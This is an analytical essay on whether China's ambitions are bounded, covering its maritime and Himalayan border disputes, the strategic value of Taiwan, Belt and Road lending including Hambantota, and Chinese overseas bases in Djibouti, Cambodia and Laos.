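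At sea, China did keep the territory it took. It drove South Vietnamese forces out of the Paracel Islands in 1974. It had held nothing in the Spratlys while its rivals occupied the better islands, but in 1988 it killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef there. In 1995 it seized Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims.

### Coast guards, sand and a lost lawsuit

Zhang (2019) finds that China then refrained from coercion in the South China Sea from 2000 to 2006. Since 2006 it has relied mostly on what *Contests of Initiative* (2021) calls a "gray zone" strategy, in which the coast guard and a militia of fishing boats press its claims while the navy stays behind them.

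The method worked at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there. China sent patrol ships and stopped imports of Philippine bananas. American diplomats thought they had arranged for both sides to leave, but only the Philippine vessels left, and China has controlled the shoal ever since.

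In 2013 Chinese dredgers began turning seven reefs in the Spratlys into artificial islands. Work peaked in the years up to 2017, according to 19FortyFive's *Concrete Fortress*. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the islands. By 2018 American officials were reporting missiles on three of them. Chinese officials call such weapons ordinary self-defense, but a foreign government that had relied on Xi's assurance would not have expected the missiles.

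The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified. In July 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources inside the nine-dash line, which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. Beijing, which had refused to take part, declared the award "null and void". The tribunal did not rule on who owns the islands, so Beijing's objection cannot have been only about lost territory.

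Clashes have since become rougher. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards carrying knives and axes stopped a Philippine mission to supply the *Sierra Madre*, a warship that Manila ran aground on Second Thomas Shoal in 1999 to hold the shoal. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer chasing a Philippine patrol boat near Scarborough Shoal accidentally hit a Chinese coast guard ship. A month later Beijing declared part of the shoal a nature reserve.

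Confrontations between China and the Philippines grew worse in the summer of 2026. In June the two navies, which normally leave such encounters to their coast guards, faced each other near Scarborough Shoal, according to *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng 2026). On July 20, *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* (Dang 2026) described men on a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy coming to blows. Within days the Chinese coast guard was using water cannon at Scarborough while Beijing held military drills near Hainan, according to *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes* (Wang 2026).

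Fravel's theory is that states are more likely to use force when their position in a dispute is weakening. This explains much of China's conduct, but it also means a defensive motive can cover a wide range of actions. A government that claims most of a sea will see its position as weakening whenever another country fishes, drills or resupplies a grounded ship there.

### The Himalayan borders

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on the edge of Aksai Chin. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China reported four deaths of its own, the first on that border in 45 years. India had recently finished a military road nearby and had put Ladakh, the region next to Aksai Chin, under direct rule from New Delhi. Fravel's 2008 article lists such roads and administrative acts among the steps that make a rival more likely to use force. But Chinese troops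 had moved forward at several points that spring, and the two governments did not agree on patrols at the last of these points until October 2024.

Bhutan has a tiny army and cannot plausibly threaten China. By Fravel's figures, the two countries disputed only 1,128 square kilometers. In the 1990s, China reportedly offered to keep 24 percent of the disputed land and drop its claim to valleys in the north if Bhutan gave up a smaller area in the west. The western land overlooks the narrow corridor that joins India's northeast to the rest of the country. In a 1998 agreement, both sides promised not to change the status quo unilaterally.

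Satellite images show that since about 2016 China has built some twenty villages and settlements on land that Bhutan regards as its own, many of them in the northern valleys that Beijing had offered to give up in a swap. The most likely purpose is to press Bhutan to accept the swap. China broke its promise to a country that had not provoked it, to improve its position against India. Among the land disputes, this is the strongest evidence against the view that Beijing only reacts to other countries' actions.

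### Why some disputes stayed open

The areas and shares below are Fravel's, as of 2005.

| Dispute | Area in km² | China's share, or the share it offered to accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 28,430 | 4% of the Pamirs, half of other sectors | Settled |
| Mongolia | 16,808 | 29% | Settled |
| Pakistan | 8,806 | 60%, after which it transferred 1,942 km² | Settled |
| Afghanistan | about 7,381 | None | Settled |
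| Vietnam, land border | 227 | 50% | Settled |
| India | 125,000 | 26% | Open |
| Bhutan | 1,128 | 24% | Open |
| Paracels, Spratlys and Senkakus | about 22 in all | No offer | Open |

A neighbor's power relative to China's does not distinguish the territorial disputes China has settled from those still open. China compromised with weak neighbors (Nepal, Laos and Tajikistan) and with the Soviet Union, and it is still in dispute with both India and Bhutan.

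The difference between land and sea fits better, and Fravel offers a reason. Remote, uninhabited islands have little bearing on the Party's hold over its people, and rival claimants have little to offer in return for concessions. Contesting the islands also takes few resources, so each side can wait. In 2005 Fravel added that China's weak navy made offshore concessions look like weakness. If that had been the main obstacle, Beijing should have become more willing to compromise as its navy grew stronger, but it has not.

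China has compromised over maritime claims. In the 1950s it removed two dashes from its map in the Gulf of Tonkin, which Kang and colleagues note was widely seen as a gesture to North Vietnam. In 2000 it agreed to a boundary there that gave Vietnam slightly more than half of the gulf. But the gulf contains none of the disputed island groups and lies away from the main shipping lanes.

The Party made territorial concessions where it wanted a neighbor's help more than the land. Strategic value explains most of the disputes that remain. The road between Xinjiang and Tibet runs through Aksai Chin, western Bhutan overlooks India's Siliguri Corridor, and the northern South China Sea includes the approaches to Hainan, where China bases its nuclear-armed submarines.

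### Wider claims, or harder enforcement?

China's claims to land and islands have hardly grown. Fravel found that China had announced all its island claims by 1951 except the one to the Senkakus, which dates from the early 1970s. Apart from Hong Kong and Macao, China has accepted the general line of the treaties under which the Qing dynasty lost almost 2 million square kilometers. Its new border agreements, some of them hundreds of pages long, would make later claims awkward. One small, recent exception is its 2020 claim to a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan, which had not come up in more than three decades of talks.

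"Only enforcement" is too mild a description of China's conduct at sea. Kang and colleagues trace the nine-dash line to an official Nationalist map of 1948, which had eleven dashes and did not explain what they meant. Beijing has since claimed "historic rights" based on the line, and in 2021 it authorized its coast guard to use force in waters that it regards as under its jurisdiction. It now uses the line to make demands about other countries' fish and oil that nobody was making in 1948.

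Taffer, writing in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, suggested that China might be using periods of both conciliation and escalation to strengthen its claims. The way the lull after 2017 ended supports this view. In October 2025 China began major dredging at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, its first significant island-building in eight years, according to *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island* (2026) by AMTI, a Washington research project that tracks such work. By the following August the landfill covered 1,458 acres, according to AMTI's *Is a New Chinese Runway Taking Flight at Antelope Reef*, compared with about 890 for the next largest island in the group.

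One analyst expects planes to land on Antelope Reef by mid-2027, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026). Chinese state media say the site is for weather forecasting and research. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative expects the military gains to be "incremental, rather than monumental", and notes that Vietnam is building up its own reefs in the Spratlys.

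China's claim to the reef is not new, since it has held the whole island group since 1974. When Vietnam protested in March, a Chinese spokesman replied that there was "no dispute" over the islands (Centre for International Law, *SCS News No.150*, 2026). Vietnam's recent friendliness toward China, including joining its "community with a shared future", did not stop the work on the reef. The new runway will be 216 nautical miles from Da Nang.

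## Would taking Taiwan satisfy China's ambitions or extend them?

China has compromised over land with most of its neighbors, but it has never offered to give up any part of its claim to Taiwan. The island has about 23 million people, an elected government and its own armed forces, and lies about 130 kilometers from the Chinese coast at its nearest point. People who think the Party's aims are limited expect it to be satisfied with taking the island. Others expect it to use Taiwan as a base for further expansion.

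### The case for unification

The Party's case starts in 1895, when the Qing dynasty lost a war to Japan and ceded Taiwan. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the United States, Britain and China announced that Japan would have to return the territories it had "stolen from the Chinese", including Taiwan. The Republic of China, which the Nationalists then ran, took over the island in 1945. Four years later the Nationalists lost the civil war on the mainland and retreated to Taiwan, and the two sides never signed a peace treaty. In Beijing's view, the People's Republic replaced the Republic of China as the only government of a single country, and the civil war has not ended.

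Beijing's case for its claim to Taiwan has gaps. The Allies promised the island to the Republic of China, whose institutions still govern it. Japan gave it up in the 1951 peace treaty, which did not name a new owner, and the People's Republic has never ruled it. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, says only the island's people can decide its future, and in surveys most of them call themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese.

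Under China's *Anti-Secession Law*, passed in March 2005, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents occur that would entail it, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". The last condition is the vaguest, and only Beijing can decide when it applies. That lets Chinese leaders start a war without provocation from Taipei, or avoid one by insisting that peaceful possibilities remain.

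China's government published its third white paper on Taiwan, the first under Xi, in August 2022, within a week of a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022) restated the government's promise to make every effort toward peaceful unification and its refusal to renounce force. It omitted a promise in the 1993 and 2000 papers not to send troops or administrators to Taiwan, as Lau (2022) reported in *Beijing cuts military and Taiwan autonomy pledges from reunification paper*.

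In a speech on November 12, 2026, Xi called unification a "historical mission" of the Party and a "natural requirement" of national rejuvenation, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for carrying forward Sun Yat-sen's legacy in national rejuvenation drive* (2026). Since the target date for rejuvenation is 2049, this implies a deadline for unification.

### A claim with an end

One view is that China's ambitions are limited, so taking Taiwan would finish the civil war and the Party would not seek other territory next, because none has this history. If that is right, the Party would want the island even if it had no strategic value.

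The best evidence that the Party wants Taiwan for reasons other than projecting power into the Pacific comes from 1950. That January the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left Taiwan outside the line in the Pacific that American forces would defend, and the Party spent the following months preparing to invade. It had almost no navy, so it could not have been planning to use the island to project power. It gave up the invasion after the Korean War broke out in June and President Harry Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

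Beijing's old pledge to keep its troops off Taiwan also suggests that it did not mainly want air and submarine bases there, since a government with that aim would have been foolish to make such an offer. The offer carried little risk while Taipei was sure to refuse it, but Beijing made it twice in formal policy papers and would have been in difficulty if Taipei had accepted. Beijing dropped the pledge in 2022, which could mean that the army now wants the bases, or that Beijing concluded from the Hong Kong protests of 2019 that it could not trust an autonomous territory to stay quiet.

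The Party has not pressed for other lost Qing territory such as Mongolia. It accepted Mongolia's independence, though it needed Soviet help at the time and could hardly have refused. Taiwan is different because the Party's defeated rival survived there, and because Taiwan's elections undercut the argument that Chinese people are better off without them. Regime security is therefore a motive for taking the island, alongside nationalism.

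### The island as a gateway

In his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial*, Elbridge Colby, now the US under secretary of defense for policy, argues that Taiwan would be a stepping stone for a China seeking to dominate Asia. China would attack members of the American coalition one at a time, starting with an exposed one, so that each defeat would persuade the others that Washington could not protect them. Taiwan would be the natural first target because it is close, Beijing already claims it, and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. The Philippines, which is militarily weak and whose northernmost islands lie less than 200 kilometers from Taiwan, would be a likely second.

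Colby also called Taiwan a "cork in China's ability to project military power beyond it", which Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* (2025) quotes as an example of exaggeration. Colby infers the sequence from what would best serve an aspiring hegemon, so it shows what Beijing could do with the island but is not evidence that anyone in Beijing has adopted the plan.

Some Chinese military writers describe Taiwan as a way out to the ocean. They worry about the first island chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, most of which belong to American allies. One Chinese analyst wrote that unification would "shatter the semi-sealed predicament of China's sea areas" and make Taiwan a "portal". Another called the island a launch pad from which aircraft could cover southern Japan and much of the Philippines. Caverley's *So What?* (2025), a thorough and skeptical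 study of Taiwan's military value, cites both.

Statements by writers at this rank cannot establish what the Politburo wants, and their reasoning is partly defensive. An early edition of the textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* warned that losing Taiwan would confine China behind the island chain and give outsiders a way to reach its coast. That fear has a basis in history. In 1950 General Douglas MacArthur described Taiwan as an "unsinkable aircraft carrier and submarine tender" for whoever held it, and American forces were stationed there until 1979.

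### Submarines and undersea microphones

*Then What?* (Talmadge and Green, 2022), an article in *International Security*, gives the most detailed account of what China would gain militarily from taking Taiwan. It focuses on the Philippine Sea, the deep water east of Taiwan where American aircraft carriers would operate in a war.

Chinese submarines are now based on shallow seas inside the island chain. To reach the Philippine Sea, they must pass through straits where American and allied sensors can listen for them. Talmadge and Green count five layers of detection, from listening arrays on the seabed to the helicopters that screen a carrier, and estimate that together these would lead to the loss of about two-thirds of the submarines. Submarines based on Taiwan's east coast would start in deep water and avoid at least three of the five layers. Their shorter journeys would also give them about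 50 percent more opportunities to attack.

Talmadge and Green think underwater microphones, or hydrophones, might matter even more. To hit a moving ship, a military must find it, fix its position closely enough to aim, and get a weapon to it. Hydrophones in the deep water off Taiwan could pick up the low-frequency noise of distant warships and show China where to point its satellites. Washington would then have to attack the satellites, which it might otherwise avoid, or keep its ships in narrower parts of the sea. In the longer run, if China built very quiet nuclear submarines, basing them on Taiwan would help it threaten shipping to Japan and South Korea and better protect its nuclear missiles at sea.

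Caverley accepts the logic but uses Talmadge and Green's own figures to argue that the gain would be small. From present bases, Chinese submarines would fire roughly 10 cruise missiles a week at a carrier group, after accounting for losses. From Taiwan, assuming no losses, they would fire about 42. China could deliver the explosive power of the extra 32 missiles within minutes by launching 18 DF-26 ballistic missiles from the mainland, and it has more than 500 missiles in that range class.

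Caverley doubts the hydrophones too. No public source reports that China has a system able to track surface ships at long range, and the makers of a Russian system advertised a range of only 55 kilometers against such ships. More importantly, hydrophones would matter only in a narrow range of circumstances. The US Space Force reported that China had more than 490 satellites capable of surveillance by mid-2024, probably enough to find carriers without hydrophones. If the United States destroyed those satellites, the hydrophones could not locate a ship precisely enough to aim at it.

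The table gives Caverley's estimates of how far from Taiwan's coast Chinese missiles could threaten American ships.

| Chinese satellites | Taiwan autonomous | Taiwan under Chinese control |
|---|---|---|
| Working as now | Thousands of missiles to 700 km, hundreds to 2,700 km | Thousands to 1,000 km, hundreds to 3,000 km |
| Out of action | Thousands to 300 km | Thousands to 600 km |

On these numbers, taking Taiwan would extend China's reach by about 300 kilometers in either case. That is a strong argument against the claim that the island would transform a war at sea. It is less reassuring about Chinese power in general, because China's reach is already so long. Caverley also assesses only current forces, so he does not refute the longer-term worry about nuclear submarines.

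Caverley is just as skeptical that China could hop from island to island. Yonaguni, the nearest Japanese island, is 110 kilometers from Taiwan, but an invasion fleet would have to cross those waters under fire to capture a place of little military use. Okinawa, which matters much more, is as far from Taiwan as it is from the mainland.

If Chinese planners agreed with him, the small military gain would not explain why Beijing wants Taiwan so badly, which would support the bounded reading. But he also cites specialists who describe belief in the island's military value as "geostrategic orthodoxy" among Chinese strategists, and officers could act on that belief even if it is mistaken.

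### A limited motive with regional effects

Even if the Party wanted only to end the civil war, taking Taiwan would change its position in other disputes. Taiwan's government holds Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the Spratlys, so Beijing would gain a new outpost among its rivals there. Beijing also claims the Senkakus because it says they belong to Taiwan. Chinese officers would have a new coast to protect, with Japanese soldiers on Yonaguni and American forces in the northern Philippines. They could easily decide that protecting it required control of places farther out, just as Balfour complained that the "gateways of India" Britain had to guard kept getting farther from India.

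Past cases of unification show no firm rule about whether it satisfies a state. After Otto von Bismarck united Germany in 1871, he declared it content with its borders and avoided war with the other great powers until he left office in 1890. His successors then built a battle fleet and demanded a world role. Communist Vietnam reunified the country in 1976 and invaded Cambodia two years later, after repeated Cambodian attacks. In both countries the later expansion depended on new leaders or new threats, so even a sincere promise by Xi to stop at Taiwan could not guarantee that China would stop there.

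If taking Taiwan led China to regional primacy, it would do so mainly by weakening American alliances. Aaron Friedberg warned almost fifteen years ago that abandoning the island could cause those alliances to "wither", according to Defense Priorities, which disputes Taiwan's importance. The damage would depend largely on how Beijing took the island. Tokyo would learn little about American promises from a voluntary union. If Washington stood aside during a blockade, its allies would have more reason to doubt it, although the United States has had no defense treaty with Taiwan since 1980. A war could do the most damage, because Washington might still be willing to protect its allies but no longer have the ships to do so. For this reason, Caverley argues that the United States might be worse off with Taiwan free and much of the Seventh Fleet sunk than with the island lost and the fleet intact.

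Frightened allies might also arm themselves instead of deferring to Beijing. Japan is buying American Tomahawk missiles and the Philippines has bought Indian-made BrahMos missiles. Together, the two countries could strike ships anywhere along Taiwan's coasts. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. Taking Taiwan would give Beijing primacy only if such governments stopped resisting, which is most likely if China took the island with few losses and Washington did nothing.

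Taiwan's factories, most of them owned by TSMC, make most of the world's advanced chips, including the processors Nvidia designs for AI. TSMC now produces some in Arizona, but a war or blockade would still cause a severe shortage. Capturing the factories would probably not give Beijing that supply, since they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and American software that foreign governments could cut off. ChinaTalk's *War for Taiwan* criticizes much of the discussion of an invasion for assuming unrealistic technological gains and ignoring the harm that even a successful invasion would do to China.

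China might still gain in relative terms. American export controls already limit its access to the best AI chips, so a long halt in Taiwanese production would probably hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. That could give Beijing an additional reason to attack, but it cannot be the origin of Beijing's claim to Taiwan, which predates TSMC's founding in 1987 by decades.

### Plans and pressure in late 2026

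US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat report that China had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no "fixed timeline" for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). They added that Chinese officials recognize that a landing would carry a high risk of failure. Experts interviewed by The Washington Times (2026) called the assessment faulty. A few months before the report, the Pentagon had concluded that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The agencies' and the Pentagon's judgments are compatible, because an army can prepare for a war that its leaders have not decided to start.

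By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed the army's preparations and left Xi and one other person as the only active members of the seven-seat commission that commands it. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip".

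In early November, China's military and coast guard had more than 100 vessels at sea in the region at one point, a larger deployment than in the last named drill around Taiwan almost a year before. A Taiwanese security official described it as a single unannounced exercise that included simulated attacks on cities (Lee and Blanchard 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*). *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Linda Yang 2026) concluded that it was more likely several overlapping operations. The official thought the fleets were rehearsing for operations in the wider western Pacific as well as for a blockade. That is weak evidence of ambitions beyond Taiwan, because China would need to keep American ships out of those waters even if it wanted only Taiwan.

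The army is also still practicing a landing. In late November it was testing a way to bring troops ashore over a floating bridge of civilian vessels in a bay in southeastern China, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026).

Chinese military flights near Taiwan seem to follow the political calendar. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, reports 294 flights in November, the highest monthly total of the year but 27 percent below November 2025. On November 2 Taiwan counted 49 aircraft, the most on any day in 2026. The average fell to four a day during the week of a summit in Shenzhen, where Xi was due to meet Trump, and there were none on November 28, when Taiwan held local elections.

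If Beijing hoped this restraint would help its preferred candidates, the results were discouraging. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022, and Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections. The American officials who thought China was unlikely to invade before then also said that another victory for the party, especially one that re-elected Lai, could lead Beijing to consider force more seriously.

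## Do the Belt and Road and overseas bases reveal a global design?

China has never claimed Sri Lanka or Djibouti as its territory, so the projects it builds and the forces it stations in such places are better evidence of whether its aims reach beyond its region than its old territorial disputes are.

In a speech in Kazakhstan in September 2013, Xi proposed an "economic belt" along the old Silk Road. A month later, in Indonesia, he added a sea route. The two became the Belt and Road Initiative, under which Chinese banks lend for railways, ports and power stations abroad and Chinese companies build them. Analysts have explained it as a way to use surplus industrial capacity, secure energy and trade routes, win diplomatic support, or make other countries dependent on China.

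### What the record totals count

Nedopil's *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1* (2026) counts 150 countries with a Belt and Road agreement. Since 2013, Chinese companies have signed $926 billion in construction contracts and announced $614 billion in investments in those countries. New deals reached a record $213.5 billion in 2025, up 75 percent from 2024, according to The Star's *China signs record US$213 billion of new 'belt and road' deals* (2026). The first half of 2026 added $126.4 billion, the most for any first half.

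These figures measure the value of deals, and much of the money does not come from the Chinese state. The 2026 total includes an $8 billion rail contract in the United Arab Emirates, which can pay for its own railways. It also includes Chinese-built battery projects in Egypt, which the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development is backing with up to $223.5 million. Private companies' share of the total rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in early 2026. Nedopil found that private companies drove the investment in 2025, while state-owned firms dominated construction. So the record totals are compatible with the sharp fall in state lending that Hass described, and are weak evidence of a plan directed from Beijing.

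### Steel, oil and votes

When Xi launched the Belt and Road, China's steel and cement plants could produce far more than the country needed, and in 2015 the government told them to move capacity abroad. David Dollar, an American economist, argued that year that no such program could absorb the surplus, because steel alone would need about $60 billion a year in extra demand. But the surplus does explain why Chinese builders were so keen. A CSIS study in 2018 found that 89 percent of the contractors on Chinese-funded transport projects were Chinese. There are also commercial reasons for the newest investments. Chinese carmakers, for example, are building factories in Morocco partly because its exports face lower European tariffs.

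Energy and raw materials also explain much of the Belt and Road. Energy made up 28.7 percent of new deals in early 2026, and metals and mining reached $21.8 billion, mostly for processing plants. China has also built oil and gas pipelines across Myanmar that bypass the Strait of Malacca. The locations of the deals fit a naval plan less well. Pakistan, whose port at Gwadar would give China a land route to the Indian Ocean, received no new deals in the first half of 2026, and the Pacific islands have received almost none since 2019. But half a year is a short period, and Pakistan is still among the largest recipients of new Chinese state loans.

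The diplomatic motive is clearest over Taiwan. The Lowy Institute's *Peak repayment* (2025) lists Honduras, Nicaragua, Solomon Islands, Burkina Faso and the Dominican Republic as countries that switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing and secured large new Chinese loans within the next 18 months.

*Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) examined Chinese state finance to African countries from 2000 to 2013, separating aid from loans on harder terms. Foreign policy, including how governments voted in the United Nations General Assembly and whether they recognized Taiwan, best explained who received the aid. Economic interests better explained the loans. *The Economist* reported in 2016, using figures from the American research group AidData, that an African country voting with China 10 percent more often could expect 86 percent more aid on average.

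That is evidence that Beijing rewards its friends, which is easier than changing their positions. *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Flores-Macías and Kreps 2013) tested whether trade changes how countries vote, using data from Africa and Latin America between 1992 and 2006. The more a country traded with China, the closer its votes on human rights moved to China's. But trade has many purposes besides winning votes, and the aid that Beijing does allocate politically is small. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues 2025), an AidData study, puts it at about $5.7 billion in a typical year, roughly what Italy gives. In 2023 it fell to $1.9 billion.

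### Hambantota

In January 2017 the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney accused Beijing of "debt-trap diplomacy", lending poor countries more than they could repay in order to extract concessions. That July Sri Lanka leased its port at Hambantota to a Chinese company for 99 years, and the port became the standard example.

The idea for a port at Hambantota came from Sri Lanka, where politicians had discussed it for decades. The Canadian firm SNC-Lavalin and then the Danish firm Ramboll studied the idea before any Chinese bank was involved. Mahinda Rajapaksa, who became president in 2005, came from the district and wanted the port built. India and the United States showed no interest in paying for it. In 2007 the Export-Import Bank of China lent $307 million for the first phase at 6.3 percent interest, and in 2012 it added $757 million at 2 percent. China Harbour, a state-owned firm, led the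 construction. *The New York Times* counted only 34 ships at the port in 2012, although it is on one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

By the time voters removed Rajapaksa in 2015, Sri Lanka was short of dollars. Most of the pressure came from sources other than China, because the country owed far more to holders of its international bonds. Chinese loans were about a tenth of the government's foreign debt by the usual count, though later research that included loans to state companies put the share near a fifth by 2021. The new government decided to raise money by bringing in an operator for the port, and two Chinese state companies made offers. China Merchants won and paid $1.12 billion for the lease and a majority stake.

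Accounts differ over who pushed for the lease. Brautigam and Rithmire (2021), in *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' Is a Myth*, present it as Colombo's way of raising cash. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Chinese negotiators had refused to ease the loan terms and insisted on a stake in the port. Both accounts may be partly right, since Colombo could have sought a deal to raise cash and then had to accept China's terms.

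China did not cancel the port loans in return for the lease. Sri Lanka put the $1.12 billion into its foreign-currency reserves and still owed the Export-Import Bank. It defaulted on its foreign debts in April 2022, and the bank later agreed to reschedule about $4.2 billion of the country's debt.

So China did not seize the port, and the Lowy Institute finds "limited evidence" that Beijing intended a debt trap anywhere. But debt still gives Beijing influence, whether or not it planned to acquire it. In August 2022, four months after Sri Lanka's default, a Chinese ship that tracks satellites and missiles docked at Hambantota, although India had objected and Colombo had first asked Beijing to delay the visit. That influence had limits. In January 2024 Sri Lanka barred foreign research ships for a year, and the port lease forbids military use without Sri Lanka's consent.

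### What the loan contracts allow

Chinese state banks keep most of their contracts secret. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2023) compares 100 of them, signed with governments in 24 developing countries, with other lenders' contracts. Every Chinese contract in the sample signed after 2014 had a broad secrecy clause. Nearly three-quarters of the 100 barred the borrower from including the loan in a joint restructuring with the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments. About 30 percent required a special bank account whose balance the lender could seize.

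Every contract in the sample from the China Development Bank, a state lender, treated a break in diplomatic relations with Beijing as a default, which let the bank demand immediate repayment. A government that recognized Taipei might therefore face a large bill in the same month. The lenders could also cancel many of the loans if the borrower changed its laws or policies in ways that hurt the lenders.

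Most of these clauses are what a lender would want when its borrowers are risky and it has no Paris Club to protect it. A later study by several of the same researchers, *How China Collateralizes* (2025), supports this view. It identified $418 billion of secured loans to 57 countries and found that the lenders preferred cash in accounts they controlled to physical assets such as ports, which banks seeking territory would have wanted. The diplomatic clause is harder to explain commercially, but it protects the Party's position on Taiwan, a long-standing core interest.

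### From lender to debt collector

Chinese state-backed lenders lent more than $50 billion to developing countries in 2016, more than all Western creditors together. The Lowy Institute calculates that new commitments have since settled at around $7 billion a year, while those countries were due to pay China five times as much, $35 billion in principal and interest, in 2025. About $22 billion of that was due from 75 of the poorest and most vulnerable countries.

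Parks and colleagues at AidData reject the idea that Chinese lending has collapsed, and count $141 billion in loans and grants in 2023. The Lowy Institute's figures differ because they cover only the debts that developing-country governments owe or guarantee and report to the World Bank, while AidData also includes loans to companies and to rich countries. By AidData's count, the United States is the largest borrower, with more than $200 billion since 2000. Lending for infrastructure in Belt and Road countries made up only 20 percent of the total between 2014 and 2023.

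China's repayment demands don't fit well with a plan to collect client states. A government that wanted obedient debtors would have good reason to keep lending, or to forgive loans in return for concessions. Chinese lenders have mostly tried to avoid losses by extending deadlines, as Western banks did in Latin America in the 1980s. When the Lowy figures came out, Beijing's spokeswoman said that "falsehoods cannot cover up the truth", according to International Business Times' *Developing Nations Face 'Tidal Wave' Of China Debt*, but she offered no other figures.

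Two kinds of lending look more strategic. The first is lending to China's neighbors. China is still the largest government lender to seven of the nine land neighbors with available data, which received a quarter of its disbursements after 2018. That pattern fits a government worried about its borders, or one seeking influence over its neighbors. The second is lending that helps Chinese companies buy foreign firms. According to AidData, the share of these loans going to sensitive fields such as robotics, microchips and quantum computing has risen from 46 to 88 percent since Beijing published its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. If Chinese lending has a global strategic purpose, it is more likely to show in these loans than in a loan for an African railway. Even so, the purchases could be the kind of insurance that Chan describes.

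Parks and colleagues conclude that Beijing wants to be a creditor that "no one can afford to alienate or antagonize". Their data establish who borrowed and on what terms, but the motive is an inference. Being such a creditor would help a Party seeking preeminence, but it would also help one that only wanted foreigners to keep quiet about Xinjiang.

### Djibouti, Ream and Ban Keun

China opened its first overseas base in August 2017 in Djibouti, on the strait that joins the Red Sea to the Gulf of Aden. The Chinese navy had patrolled nearby against pirates since late 2008. In 2011 Beijing had to move some 35,000 citizens out of Libya, and in 2015 its warships evacuated several hundred people from Yemen. It therefore had plausible reasons to want a supply point in Djibouti. The United States, France, Japan and Italy have bases there too.

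The base has done little of what Beijing said it was for. The US Department of War's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), finds that the base had not supported any civilian evacuations by 2024 and did not help in the Red Sea crisis, when the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking merchant ships. Beijing instead talked privately with the Houthis to secure safe passage for Chinese vessels. The base has mainly let the navy stay in the region and conduct military diplomacy.

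This record has evidence on both sides. The official reason for the base was incomplete at best. But with a base beside a war on shipping, Beijing chose to bargain for its own ships and leave the fighting to others, which a power that wanted to police the world's sea lanes would not have done.

The second site, at Ream in Cambodia, lies on the Gulf of Thailand. China paid to expand the naval base there and kept two warships at its pier before a joint logistics and training center opened in April 2025. Cambodia denies having granted China special privileges or a foreign base. In January 2026 it let an American warship dock, according to ABC News' *Cambodia hosts Chinese military for largest Golden Dragon joint exercise yet* (2026), and it plans to resume exercises with American forces in February 2027. Still, the joint drill with China that began at Ream on November 25 was the largest since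 the series started in 2016. Ream is about as far from the Strait of Malacca as from the Spratlys, so it would help China watch the approaches to the South China Sea in a regional war, but it is too close to China to be a sign of worldwide reach.

A joint China-Laos support and training center opened on September 29, 2026, at Ban Keun airport, north of the Lao capital. China Military Online's *China-Laos Joint Support and Training Center Opens at Ban Keun Airport* (2026) describes it as jointly run, meant to help train Lao pilots, and not directed at any third party. AsiaOne's *Attack aircraft, military vehicles visible at new China-Laos base, satellite images show* (2026) reports that a satellite image taken the next day showed what analysts believe were eight K-8 light attack jets and more than two dozen support vehicles on an unfinished runway. The K-8 is mostly a training aircraft, and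 Laos was thought to own four. ABC News' *China opens joint airfield in Laos with eyes on its military role* (2026) calls the site Beijing's first overseas facility focused on air power.

Lintner (2026), in *Belt and Road paving way for China's military presence in SE Asia*, argues that more than a decade of Chinese loans, including those for a $6 billion railway, probably left Laos too indebted to refuse the training. If that is right, Laos is a better example of a debt trap than Hambantota. Laos does depend on China, by far its largest creditor, but Lintner cites no demand from Beijing and no debt relief given in exchange. Laos is also a one-party communist state friendly with Beijing, and it may have wanted the training.

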